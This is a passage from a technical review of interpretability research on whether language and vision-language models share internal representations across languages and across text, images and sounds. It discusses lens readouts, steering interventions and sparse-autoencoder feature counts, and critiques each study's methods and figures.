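No language clearly dominated BLOOM's middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. BLOOM still represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences. The logit lens could show such symbols for a neutral space if no language's words happened to lie close to it. The lens may work badly on BLOOM, but the similarity test doesn't depend on it. A model can therefore share meanings across languages even when its middle layers don't read as any one language, which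 makes it more likely that the English words the lens finds in Llama are labels for shared concepts.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the shared space. They recorded Llama 3's middle-layer states for the English words "Good" and "Bad", and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese ones. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese words did, with little loss of fluency. Results were similar for Llama 2. When they steered its Spanish texts towards negative sentiment, the English pair lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish pair lowered it only to 0.143. The shift is small, but a model with a separate Spanish space should not respond better to English words than to Spanish ones.

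### Arithmetic, code, images and sounds

At least some of the same tests can be run on any type of input the model accepts. In the table, each intervention uses English words to change how the model handles the other type of input.

| Input | Models | Matching pairs more similar? | English word against the input's own token | Largest effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama 2, Llama 3 | Yes | About equal until layer 25, then the numeral leads | Over 90% of 846 sums changed as intended |
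| Python code | Llama 2 | Not tested | English word leads until the final layers | 67% of 159 function calls changed |
| Images | LLaVA, Chameleon | Yes | Not tested | Over 80% of 48 colour changes |
| Sounds | SALMONN | Yes | Not tested | Probability of "yes" moved the expected way |

For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues compared expressions such as "5+3" with English versions such as "five plus three". These are bound to be similar, because the word "five" and the digit 5 already have similar vectors when they enter the model. A more informative result is that "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. The evidence for an English anchor is weaker here than for Chinese, because under the hypothesis the English word should lead, and in Llama 3 it only tied with the numeral.

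The arithmetic intervention changed the number the model was about to write. Given "4=1+", Llama would normally write 3. The researchers added the difference between its states for "two" and "three", taken from sums written in English. At the best strength, the model wrote 2 and then added "+1" to make the sum correct in over 90% of cases. They take this as a change in the model's reasoning. However, once the model has written 2, it can complete "4=1+2" as it would any other text. They also intervened late, at layer 25 of Llama 3 and layer 30 of Llama 2, so the intervention may have affected the choice of number more than the calculation.

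When Llama 2 processes code, its middle layers seem to continue the program in English. After a comma in a list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that actually came next. Before an argument in a function call, they were closer to the argument's name (such as "end") than to the expression the programmer had written. Python's "range" function accepts either an end value or a start and an end. Adding the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" at the opening bracket made the model write the two-value version in up to 67% of cases. English words therefore affect how the model processes code, but programs contain many English words and comments, so code is an easier case for sharing than images.

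### Images

Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA and Chameleon on 1,000 photographs and their captions from a standard dataset. In both models, the middle-layer state for a photograph was more similar to the state for its own caption than to those for other captions. They note that neither model was explicitly trained to make matching pictures and words similar, and conclude that the similarity comes only from learning to predict the next token. That argument is stronger for Chameleon than for LLaVA, because LLaVA receives its images through CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

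The baseline is also easy to beat because the other captions described different photographs, so a model that could tell kitchens from beaches would pass. In another experiment, the researchers compared English sentences with a logical notation for their meaning and used a stricter control. They swapped the names in the notation for sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", so that it contained the same words but no longer matched the sentence. Matching pairs were still more similar than swapped ones, though BLOOM did little better than chance. An equivalent test for images would compare a photograph of a dog chasing a cat with a caption about a cat chasing a dog.

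They also used the logit lens on individual image patches. In images of a single colour (red, green, blue or black), the token nearest to a patch in LLaVA was the colour's name up to slightly more than 20% of the time in the middle layers. This is far above chance, since the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. In ordinary photographs, nouns from the correct caption and the name of the object shown in a patch both scored higher on the patches than nouns from an unrelated caption.

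The prompts may have contributed to the alignment. LLaVA received the question "What is the color in the image?" before the image, so its colour words could partly be the beginnings of an answer. Running the test with no question, or with an unrelated one, would show how much of the alignment does not depend on the question.

For the intervention, the researchers gave Chameleon an image with two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the state at every patch of one colour with the output vector for the name of a third colour minus the output vector for the old one. They then asked the model for the two colours and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the new colour and the unchanged one. The unchanged colour is a control, because an intervention that just made the model more likely to name the new colour would have affected both colours in the answer. At the best layers,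 over 80% of answers were correct.

So Chameleon can use a word's vector where it expects part of an image. This doesn't show that its own representation of a blue patch resembles the word "blue", since the inserted vector may have worked like a written label on that part of the image. The interventions also cover only four colours, because Chameleon often failed to recognise others. It couldn't answer harder questions about the images even without interventions.

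### Sounds

The model was SALMONN, which accepts audio and writes text, and the recordings were 1,000 ten-second clips with short labels, such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". The middle-layer states for a sound and its label were more similar than those for mismatched pairs. Again, the mismatched labels were not chosen to be difficult.

The animal-sound intervention is better designed than the one on colours. Wu and colleagues played 1,000 animal sounds and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the output vector for another animal's name and subtracted the vector for the name of the recorded animal. The other animal was a non-mammal if the recorded one was a mammal, and vice versa. Stronger interventions moved the probability of "yes" further in the expected direction. Because the answer was "yes" or "no", the model could not succeed by repeating the inserted word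 and had to combine the new animal with what it knows about mammals. But the result is a change in probability, which doesn't show how often the answer changed.

### Text as the anchor

If the dominant kind of training data anchors the shared space, text should play the same role for images that English plays for French. The middle layers of a model trained mostly on text would represent a photograph of an elephant near the word "elephant", as Llama's middle layers represent 今天 near "today". A model trained mostly on images might instead represent the word near photographs of elephants.

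Wu and colleagues didn't test this part of the hypothesis on images or sounds. The test compares two tokens, and many models that accept images have no image tokens in their vocabulary. Applied to a photograph in LLaVA, the lens has to return text, whether or not the model represents the photograph in a text-like way. A readout of "red" shows that the state is closer to "red" than to other words, but the lens has no non-text options to compare it with. For languages, the lens could at least return either English or Chinese words.

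There is also no comparison between models for images like the one that makes the language results convincing. In language, the anchor is English in Llama, Chinese in Baichuan-2, and absent in BLOOM. LLaVA and SALMONN both began as text models and later learned to accept another type of input, so text is dominant in both.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents things the way the last layer does. This assumption becomes less accurate further from the output, and readouts from early layers are often gibberish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

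The idea is to change the residual stream slightly at one layer and measure how the final layer changes, both at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 text passages, and apply the result before the usual output step:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

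$W_U$ is the matrix of output vectors, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging over many texts picks out directions that generally lead the model to output a word, now or later, rather than those that do so only in one sentence.

In the Gemma example in *J-Space*, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything useful. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's readouts start to make sense about 38% of the way through the model. The lens can only show single tokens, so an idea like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all.

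The researchers can also use the lens to swap two concepts. They measure how strongly the state points along the directions for two words, exchange the two values, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If a state scores 5 on "Spanish" and 1 on "French", it scores 1 on "Spanish" and 5 on "French" after the swap.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples resembles the "small" and "large" experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model "in some sense" thinks in English here.

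The swap shows that the model uses the direction labelled "big" when it writes Chinese, which rules out a separate Chinese circuit for the same step. But the label comes from the direction's average effect on the model's output. If most of the text used for averaging was English, a language-neutral direction for large size would also get the label "big", and the same swap would work. So the result fits the second and third positions as well as the first.

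### Swapping Spanish for French

Another experiment suggests that the lens shows only some of what a model represents about language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that didn't name its language. They then set several tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activity while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
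| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers changed on nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or use it to work something out, but the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence in a readout doesn't mean the model is using it.

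The model must therefore have at least two representations of the language, one that it uses to name and reason about Spanish and another that keeps its writing in Spanish. This may explain why using the lens to swap the concepts of Spanish and French did not change the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues could change it because they swapped features that detect the language of the text, such as those for French quotation marks.

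Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the part of the model's activity that the Jacobian lens describes never accounts for more than 10% of the variation. This seriously limits what the lens can show about whether the model thinks in English. Most of what the model represents doesn't show up as words, so even if the readable part looks English, the rest may not. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, the model could still write fluently and recognise sentiment but did much worse at translation. These word-related directions seem to matter most when the model has to pass a concept from one process to another.

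The researchers also swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in questions about it, and got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the part the lens can read, or that its number directions don't match the number tokens. Either explanation would fit the tie between number words and numerals in Llama 3.

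### A face made of text

Gurnee and colleagues say in their introduction that the lens showed the model recognising "an image of a face", but their appendix calls the same example the "ASCII-face" prompt. ASCII art is a picture made from keyboard characters, so the face apparently reached the model as ordinary text. The appendix also reports that another lens, trained to predict the model's output, gave whitespace as its readout on this prompt, as one would expect for a drawing made of characters. The example suggests that the model can recognise a shape laid out in text, but it isn't evidence of how the model represents a photograph.

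They suggest that a language model may keep intermediate results in a form close to words because it can only act by producing tokens. If so, they predict that a model that can also generate images might develop a visual component in the same part of its activity. They add that the words may also reflect the model's input, which is mostly text.

On this account, image patches may read as words because of the form of the model's output, whereas Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to the dominant training data. Both explanations predict that patches will read as words in LLaVA, which learned mostly from text and writes only text. Their predictions differ for a model that learned mostly from text but also generates images. Its middle layers should still favour words if training data is the cause, but should be partly visual if output is the cause.

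Chameleon would be a good model to start with because its vocabulary contains both image codes and words, so a lens applied to its image patches could return either. An image code has no one-word translation, so researchers could not repeat the Chinese comparison exactly. They could still measure how much of the lens's probability goes to image codes and how much to words at each layer, as Wu and colleagues did for English and Chinese.

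## Counting the features that text and images share

A readout lens can only return words, so it can't show whether a model has a separate, wordless feature for elephants in photographs. A sparse autoencoder can, because its features don't have to correspond to words. Researchers have therefore looked for features that respond to both text and images, much as Lindsey and colleagues counted those that respond to both English and French.

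### Pictures of a bridge

The best-known evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues, who in 2024 trained their dictionaries on text alone, using the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that is now several generations old. When they gave the model images, some features responded to relevant ones, including the features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The bridge feature also works across languages. It had the highest average activity of any feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Greek, Russian and several other languages.

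The dictionary's training did not encourage it to describe images well, so a relevant match suggests that the model itself represents pictures of the bridge and mentions of it along a common direction.

Templeton and colleagues say that many of their features are multimodal, but they give examples and no fraction. They chose the four features above for being easy to interpret, and they warn that these don't represent the whole dictionary. They also had another Claude model rate the relevance of about 1,000 activations of each feature, but the activations came from text, so the ratings can't show how often the bridge feature responds to photographs of something else.

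Their method could not have produced a meaningful fraction anyway, because a dictionary trained on text has no entries for patterns that occur only in images. It can describe a photograph only with text features, if at all, so any count would leave out the features that images don't share with text.

### Dictionaries that split by modality

Training a dictionary on both kinds of input removes this problem, and the results look very different. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, did this for CLIP, its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2. These models turn a whole image or caption into a single vector, and they place matching images and captions close together. The researchers collected 600,000 such vectors from a standard set of captioned photographs. For each dictionary entry $i$, they calculated how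 much of its activity came from images:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

Here $z_i$ is the entry's average activity over images or over captions. An entry that averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.75. Image-only entries score 1, text-only entries score 0, and an entry with equal averages scores 0.5.

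In all four models, most entries scored close to 0 or 1. The split was even sharper when the researchers weighted entries by their activity. Almost all the activity came from entries that respond to only one modality.

A dictionary can vary from one training run to the next, so the researchers checked whether the split was an accident of a single run. Five SigLIP2 dictionaries with different random starting points matched poorly overall, with an average similarity of 0.16. But about 99% of the activity was in 512 of the 4,096 entries, and those matched with a similarity of 0.92. The most active entries also stayed much the same when the training data varied from five images per caption to five captions per image.

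CLIP can still find the right caption for a photograph, so its image features and text features must be related. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for pairs of entries that tend to be active on matching pictures and captions and that point in similar directions. For example, an image entry for surfboards was linked to a group of caption entries about surfing. The model seems to have two connected sets of features rather than one shared set.

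### Why one concept can get two entries

The split doesn't necessarily mean the model has two concepts. Images and captions occupy separate regions of these models' vector spaces, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. Much of the gap is an offset between the average image vector and the average caption vector that doesn't depend on content.

Training a model to match pictures to captions does little to remove the offset. Suppose the score for image $x$ and caption $y$ is the dot product $x \cdot y$, and we add the same vector $\delta$ to every caption. The score becomes $x \cdot y + x \cdot \delta$. The second term is the same for every caption, so the best caption for that image doesn't change.

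The offset matters for a sparse autoencoder because of the penalty on activity. Take a concept whose direction $c$ has length 1 and is the same for images and text. Add an offset of 0.5 for images and −0.5 for text, along a direction $u$ at right angles to $c$:

$$x = c + 0.5\,u, \qquad y = c - 0.5\,u$$

A dictionary with one shared entry for the concept needs a second entry for the modality, so its total activity on the image is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A dictionary with a separate image entry pointing along $c + 0.5\,u$ rebuilds the same vector using only that entry, with an activity of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25}$, or about 1.12. The same is true of the caption. Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors perfectly, but the one that splits the concept has a smaller penalty. Its image and caption entries have a cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.4, so they look like different features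 even though the concept is identical.

Splitting a concept into separate image and text entries also uses twice as many entries, so whether it happens depends on the size of the dictionary. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified autoencoder that activates one entry at a time. If images and text represent each of $n$ concepts in different directions, and concepts are rare enough, a dictionary with at least $2n$ entries minimises its error by giving every direction its own entry. A smaller dictionary has to merge some of them. A larger dictionary could therefore produce a smaller shared fraction for the same model.

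Lee and colleagues also have evidence that the image and text directions really differ. They trained separate dictionaries on images and captions for four models, including CLIP and SigLIP2, and paired the entries that were active on the same captioned photographs. Pairs that were active together more reliably tended to have closer directions, but even the best pairs were far from matching. For example, the cosine distance between the image and text entries was 0.42 for baseball and 0.50 for policemen. Each dictionary had its own constant term, which could absorb a uniform offset, so the difference between images and text is probably more complicated than the single shift in the example above.

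Papadimitriou and colleagues describe another way that an entry can become active for only one modality. Many of their single-modality entries had directions that were poor at distinguishing images from text when used as classifiers. A nearly neutral direction can still produce a single-modality entry because an autoencoder activates an entry only if its score exceeds a threshold or ranks among the highest. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to an entry's score for both a picture and its caption, the offset adds 0.2 for the picture and subtracts 0.2 for the caption, and the threshold is 1.1. The entry is active on the picture, where it scores 1.2, and inactive on the caption, where it scores 0.8. Its activity looks entirely visual, though most of the score comes from the shared concept.

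### Dictionaries that favour sharing

If the ordinary penalty encourages splitting, a different training method might recover shared features. Researchers have tried several.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studies the same four models with a technique called matching pursuit. The autoencoder picks the entry that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and chooses the next entry to fit what is left. For a photograph of a zebra, the early choices may be specific to images. Once the autoencoder has subtracted them, the remainder is more like the remainder of a caption about a zebra, and the later choices can be the same for both. This method produced many more entries with modality scores near 0.5 than standard autoencoders did.

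*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) takes a more direct approach and treats each picture and its caption as a group. The usual group penalty for an entry is $\sqrt{z_{\text{image}}^2 + z_{\text{text}}^2}$, where the two terms are its activations on the picture and the caption. If one entry is active at 1 on both, the penalty is 1.41. If two separate entries are each active at 1 on only one of them, the total penalty is 2. The group penalty therefore favors sharing, which reverses the incentive in the ordinary penalty.

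The most thorough test is by Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. They added a small reward for giving a picture and its caption similar active features to a matching-pursuit autoencoder. For a batch of $b$ pairs, the extra term in the loss is:

$$-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} z^{\text{image}}_j \cdot z^{\text{text}}_j$$

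With $\beta$ around 0.0001, most entries in the dictionaries responded to both images and text. A few very active entries responded to only one, and these accounted for the gap between the two modalities. They seemed to respond to things like badly cropped photographs or patterns in names.

The reward might create shared features that the model doesn't have, a concern that also applies to Bogdanov and Huang's contrastive dictionary for languages. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. When a shared concept had different directions in the two modalities, the ordinary and aligned dictionaries recovered the original pattern of features equally well, with an accuracy of about 0.82. When the directions were identical, accuracy was 0.29 for the ordinary dictionary and 0.52 for the aligned one. Since the ordinary dictionary did worst when the concept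 really was shared, finding separate text and image features with it is weak evidence that the model separates its concepts. The aligned dictionary wasn't very reliable in that case either.

On six real models, the aligned dictionaries rebuilt the vectors almost as accurately as the ordinary ones. The largest loss was in the smaller CLIP model, where the share of variation captured fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. The losses are small partly because the researchers chose the largest $\beta$ that kept them below five percentage points. Lee and colleagues argue that forcing image and text entries together must reduce accuracy when their directions differ. That is consistent with these small losses if the differences are moderate and the reward is weak.

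Dhimoïla and colleagues also divided the similarity between pictures and their captions that came from shared entries by the similarity that came from single-modality entries. In their figures, this ratio rose more than tenfold only for the smaller CLIP model (0.33 to 4.23) and by factors of 1.6 to 3.9 for the others, although they say it rose more than tenfold across models. Removing all single-modality entries hardly affected the models' ability to match pictures with captions in five of the six cases. In the smaller CLIP model, it lowered recall, the rate of finding the right match, by 0.125.

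In this family of models, the measured proportion of features that text and images share ranges from almost none to most, depending on how researchers train the dictionary. The corresponding effect for languages was large, but it never raised the proportion of shared features from almost none to a majority.

### Counts in models that write text

CLIP-style models produce one vector for a whole image and don't generate text. Models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL have a vector for every image patch at every layer, so researchers can measure where text and images share the most features. Fewer studies have examined these models, and their results disagree.

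In the early layers, image vectors seem to be unlike the activity that text produces. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) took a dictionary trained on a text-only model and continued training it on activity from a multimodal model built from that model. The dictionary's directions stayed close to the originals when this training used only text tokens, but moved further when it included image tokens, especially in the early layers. This fits the idea that an adapter produces image vectors some way from the language model's usual activity.

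In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) counted features in LLaVA-Next, which combines a 7-billion-parameter language model with a CLIP image encoder. They used captioned images to train a dictionary of about 32,000 entries at each of five layers between 8 and 24. For a random sample of entries, human raters separately described the image patches and the text that activated each entry, and labelled the entry multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The proportion of multimodal entries rose with depth, and the researchers conclude that text and images have largely separate representations that become more shared in later layers.

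The trend is based on 25 entries per layer. If the true proportion were 40%, a sample of that size would typically be off by about ten percentage points, so only a large change from layer to layer would be reliable. The dictionaries were also sparse, with an average of five active entries per token, so they may miss shared features that are weakly active. The model may also make little use of the sharing that appears on the image patches late in the network, because its descriptions stayed just as coherent when Rajaram and colleagues set all the image positions to zero after layer 12.

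Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) give the most detailed count in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained dictionaries on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 256 active entries per token, and collected the image regions and caption words that activated each entry most. One AI model described each image region. Another summarised what the regions had in common, summarised the text examples separately, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. An entry counted as multimodal if it had both an image summary and a text summary.

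The table gives their results for interpretable entries. Multiplying the first two columns gives the proportion of entries that respond to both text and images with a matching meaning. The last column gives this proportion for the researchers' own type of dictionary, which discourages an entry from being active in several unrelated regions of an image.

| Layer | Entries with an image theme and a text theme | Of these, themes that match | Matching entries, ordinary dictionary | Matching entries, region-based dictionary |
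|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 18% |

The first two columns differ because most entries respond to something in both text and images, but in about two-thirds of those cases the two things are unrelated. One entry in the region-based dictionary responds to pug dogs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in pictures and to Pomeranian dogs in text. Some entries, such as one for a dog with its tongue out, do respond to the same thing in both, like the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Counting every entry that is active in both modalities as shared would give a total about three times too high.

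Even the matching entries need some caution, because the judge counted any positive consistency score as a match. To interpret a figure of 20–25%, one would need to know how often the judge finds agreement between an image summary from one entry and a text summary from another. Lindsey and colleagues used unrelated paragraphs as the equivalent baseline for languages.

Liao and colleagues emphasise that their region-based dictionary improves consistency, and it does so among multimodal entries at every layer. But it also has far more image-only entries. At layer 15, switching to it lowers the multimodal share from 68% to 40%, so the proportion of all entries with a matching meaning falls from 22% to 14%. As with the embedding models, the choice of dictionary affects the result more than the choice of layer.

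In their ordinary dictionary, sharing does not rise with depth, whereas it does in the raters' results for LLaVA-Next. The studies differ in almost every respect, including the model, the sparsity of the dictionary and who did the judging, so it would be a mistake to choose one trend over the other. Neither study covers the last few layers, where sharing between languages falls, so it remains unclear whether sharing between text and images follows the same rise and fall.

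### How far the numbers can be compared with those for languages

None of these figures can be compared directly with the overlap Lindsey and colleagues found between translations. They measured overlap for a particular pair of texts, whereas Liao and colleagues counted how many entries in the whole dictionary have two matching meanings. A model that used a few hundred shared entries on every picture and caption, and thousands of unshared ones only rarely, would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

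*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) comes closest to the language method. The study gave LLaVA 1.5 images and text for the same object category and listed the 1% of dictionary entries most active for each. The two lists overlapped in most of the categories examined. The paper presents this result as preliminary and qualitative, so it shows that overlap exists but not how it compares with the overlap between English and French.

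The modality score can be roughly compared with the entropy score that Harrasse and colleagues used for their five languages, because both measure how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the kinds of input. With two kinds of input, a modality score of 0.5 corresponds to an entropy score of 1, a score of 0.9 to 0.47 and a score of 0.99 to 0.08. Most entries in Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries would therefore have entropy scores near zero, whereas the average in the multilingual models rose sharply in the middle layers. The comparison is loose because one score measures only how often a feature is active, while the other also measures how strongly. The models differ too, since an embedding model's output vector isn't equivalent to a language model's middle layer.

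Languages also have something like an offset, since features specific to one language are active on most of its tokens. Yet ordinary dictionaries found many features that English and French share, most likely because two languages are closer together than images and text are, relative to the differences between concepts. Researchers could test this by measuring both distances in one multilingual model that accepts images.

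A proper comparison would apply the paragraph method to photographs and detailed captions, with captions of other, similar photographs as the baseline. Running French and English captions through the same dictionary would then give a figure for features shared across languages, to compare with the figure for images.

### Does sharing grow with model size?

None of these studies measures what fraction of features text and images share in generative models of several sizes. Rajaram and colleagues and Liao and colleagues each used a single model with about 7 billion parameters. There is only modest evidence that larger models share more features across languages, and the direct equivalent for images is untested.

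Dhimoïla and colleagues' results allow a small, related comparison because they include a smaller and a larger version of both CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Each figure below is the ratio described earlier, the picture-caption similarity due to shared entries divided by the similarity due to single-modality entries.

| Model | Ordinary dictionary | Aligned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
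| CLIP, smaller | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP, larger | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 8.74 | 16.58 |

With the ordinary dictionary, the ratio is two to five times as high in the larger models, but with the aligned dictionary, size makes almost no difference. This suggests that size may affect how easily an ordinary dictionary finds what images and text share, rather than how much they share. Two pairs of models can't settle this, and the larger CLIP model also divides images into smaller patches. But size could have had the same effect in the comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model.

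The better-known evidence on size concerns separate networks. To test their platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues measured whether vision models and language models grow more alike as they improve. Because the vectors of two networks have different dimensions and no common directions, they compared neighbours. They took about a thousand images with captions, found the ten images nearest to each image according to the vision model, and found the ten captions nearest to its caption according to the language model. The score for image $i$ is the proportion of neighbours in common:

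$$m_i = \frac{\lvert N_{\text{vision}}(i) \cap N_{\text{language}}(i) \rvert}{10}$$

Language models that predicted text better had higher average scores, and so did more capable vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this reflects a strong match with a lot of noise or a weak match.

By chance, two unrelated networks would share about 10 neighbours in 1,000, a score of 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance. This baseline depends on the number of images and not on the size of the network. That is an important advantage, because some other measures of similarity rise with size even when there is nothing to find. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities within one network with all those in the other. For two networks whose vectors are pure noise, with $d_1$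 and $d_2$ dimensions and $n$ examples, it comes to roughly:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_1\, d_2}{(n + d_1)(n + d_2)}}$$

With 1,000 examples, two networks whose activity is unrelated noise have a CKA score of about 0.5 if each has 1,000 dimensions and about 0.8 if each has 4,000. The inflation is usually smaller in real networks, because their activity is concentrated in fewer directions than noise is, but a rising score could still be due only to wider networks. A fair re-test would require shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the images, recomputing the score, and counting only the amount by which the original score exceeds the shuffled one. This correction should affect CKA much more than the neighbour score.

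Correcting for chance doesn't deal with Koepke and colleagues' objection that two good models can reasonably choose different neighbours. The score also depends on the number of images. Among a thousand varied photographs, there may be only a dozen cars, and any two models that recognise cars will choose many of the same neighbours. Among a million photographs there would be thousands of cars, and the models would have to agree on which of them are most alike. A good score on the small set could therefore show only that both models sort images into the same broad categories. It is harder to tell whether larger models also agree on finer distinctions, but this is more relevant to specific features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

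Even strong convergence between separate networks would not imply shared features within a single network. If a network's vectors are all rotated by the same angle, every image keeps the same neighbours but every feature points in a new direction. Images and captions inside a multimodal model could likewise be organised in the same way but use different features, as Lee and colleagues found for baseball. Similarity between models trained on different single languages would not imply shared features either.

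Researchers could use Liao and colleagues' method to test the effect of model size directly, since Qwen2.5-VL comes in several sizes and the method's code is public. They would have to try several dictionary sizes for each model, because larger models would need larger dictionaries, which can more easily split a concept into separate image and text features.

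## Tracing and editing circuits across text and images

The best evidence that languages share circuits came from editing features. Lindsey and colleagues put features from English prompts into French and Chinese ones, and the model gave the correct new answer in the language of the prompt. Researchers could run the same experiment with images. Suppose a model sees a photograph of a snowy street and has to name the opposite of the temperature it shows, so it normally answers "hot". If images and text share circuits, replacing the features for cold with features for heat recorded on a sentence about a desert should change the answer to "cold". Features from a photograph of a desert should change the answer to a written question in the same way.

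In the language experiment, the researchers changed the operation, the operand and the language separately. For a question about an image, the operation is the task and the operand is what the image shows. The form of the output corresponds to the language, and it can vary only in models that generate images as well as text. Researchers have tested all three, but in separate studies with different models and methods, so the evidence is more scattered than it is for "small" and "large".

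### Taking the task from text and applying it to a picture

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) tested whether a task inferred from text could be transferred to an image. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens" and "Italy: Rome", a language model infers that the task is to name capitals. In the middle layers, the residual stream at the token just before the next answer holds a compressed description of the task, which researchers call a task vector. Luo and colleagues ran a model on five text examples and saved this vector at one layer. They then gave the model a picture with no examples or instructions, and replaced the model's state at the same layer and position with the saved vector. If the vector came from the capitals task and the picture was a French flag, the model should answer "Paris".

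They did this for six tasks, including an animal's Latin name and the colour of a food, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 have separate image encoders, while Mantis-Fuyu has none and maps raw image patches into the language model with a single linear step. The table gives the average accuracy on pictures. Repeating the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

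| How the model received the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Task vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |
| Task vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

The vector from text did best in every model, even though the question was about a picture. LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from several example images, so it has no results for them. The Mantis-Fuyu result matters because that model has no caption-trained encoder to connect pictures to words in advance.

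With text examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing, and often just described the picture or repeated the examples. But the models process a prompt from left to right, so the task vector must already have existed at the end of the examples. They didn't apply it to the picture until the researchers inserted it in the right place. Poor performance on prompts that mix text and images is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the two separately.

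Transfer also worked in reverse, though less well. Vectors from image examples gave 25% accuracy on text questions in Mantis-Fuyu and 42% in Idefics2, against 34% and 65% for vectors from text examples. Some of this shortfall seems to come from weak image vectors rather than the switch from images to text. On the task of naming an animal's young, the image vectors almost never worked on either text (4–5%) or pictures (3–5%). Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples make noisier vectors because the model has to recognise each flag or animal before it can work out the task. The logit lens gives some support for this. For the currency task, it showed "currency" as the top word with both kinds of example, but for the flavour of foods it showed "flavor" with text examples and "yes" with images.

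The image models had apparently inherited these vectors from text models. LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 each started as a text-only model, and vectors taken from those original models worked on pictures at least as well as the image models' own (37% against 32%, and 52% against 51%). Training on images seems to have connected pictures to mechanisms the models already used for text.

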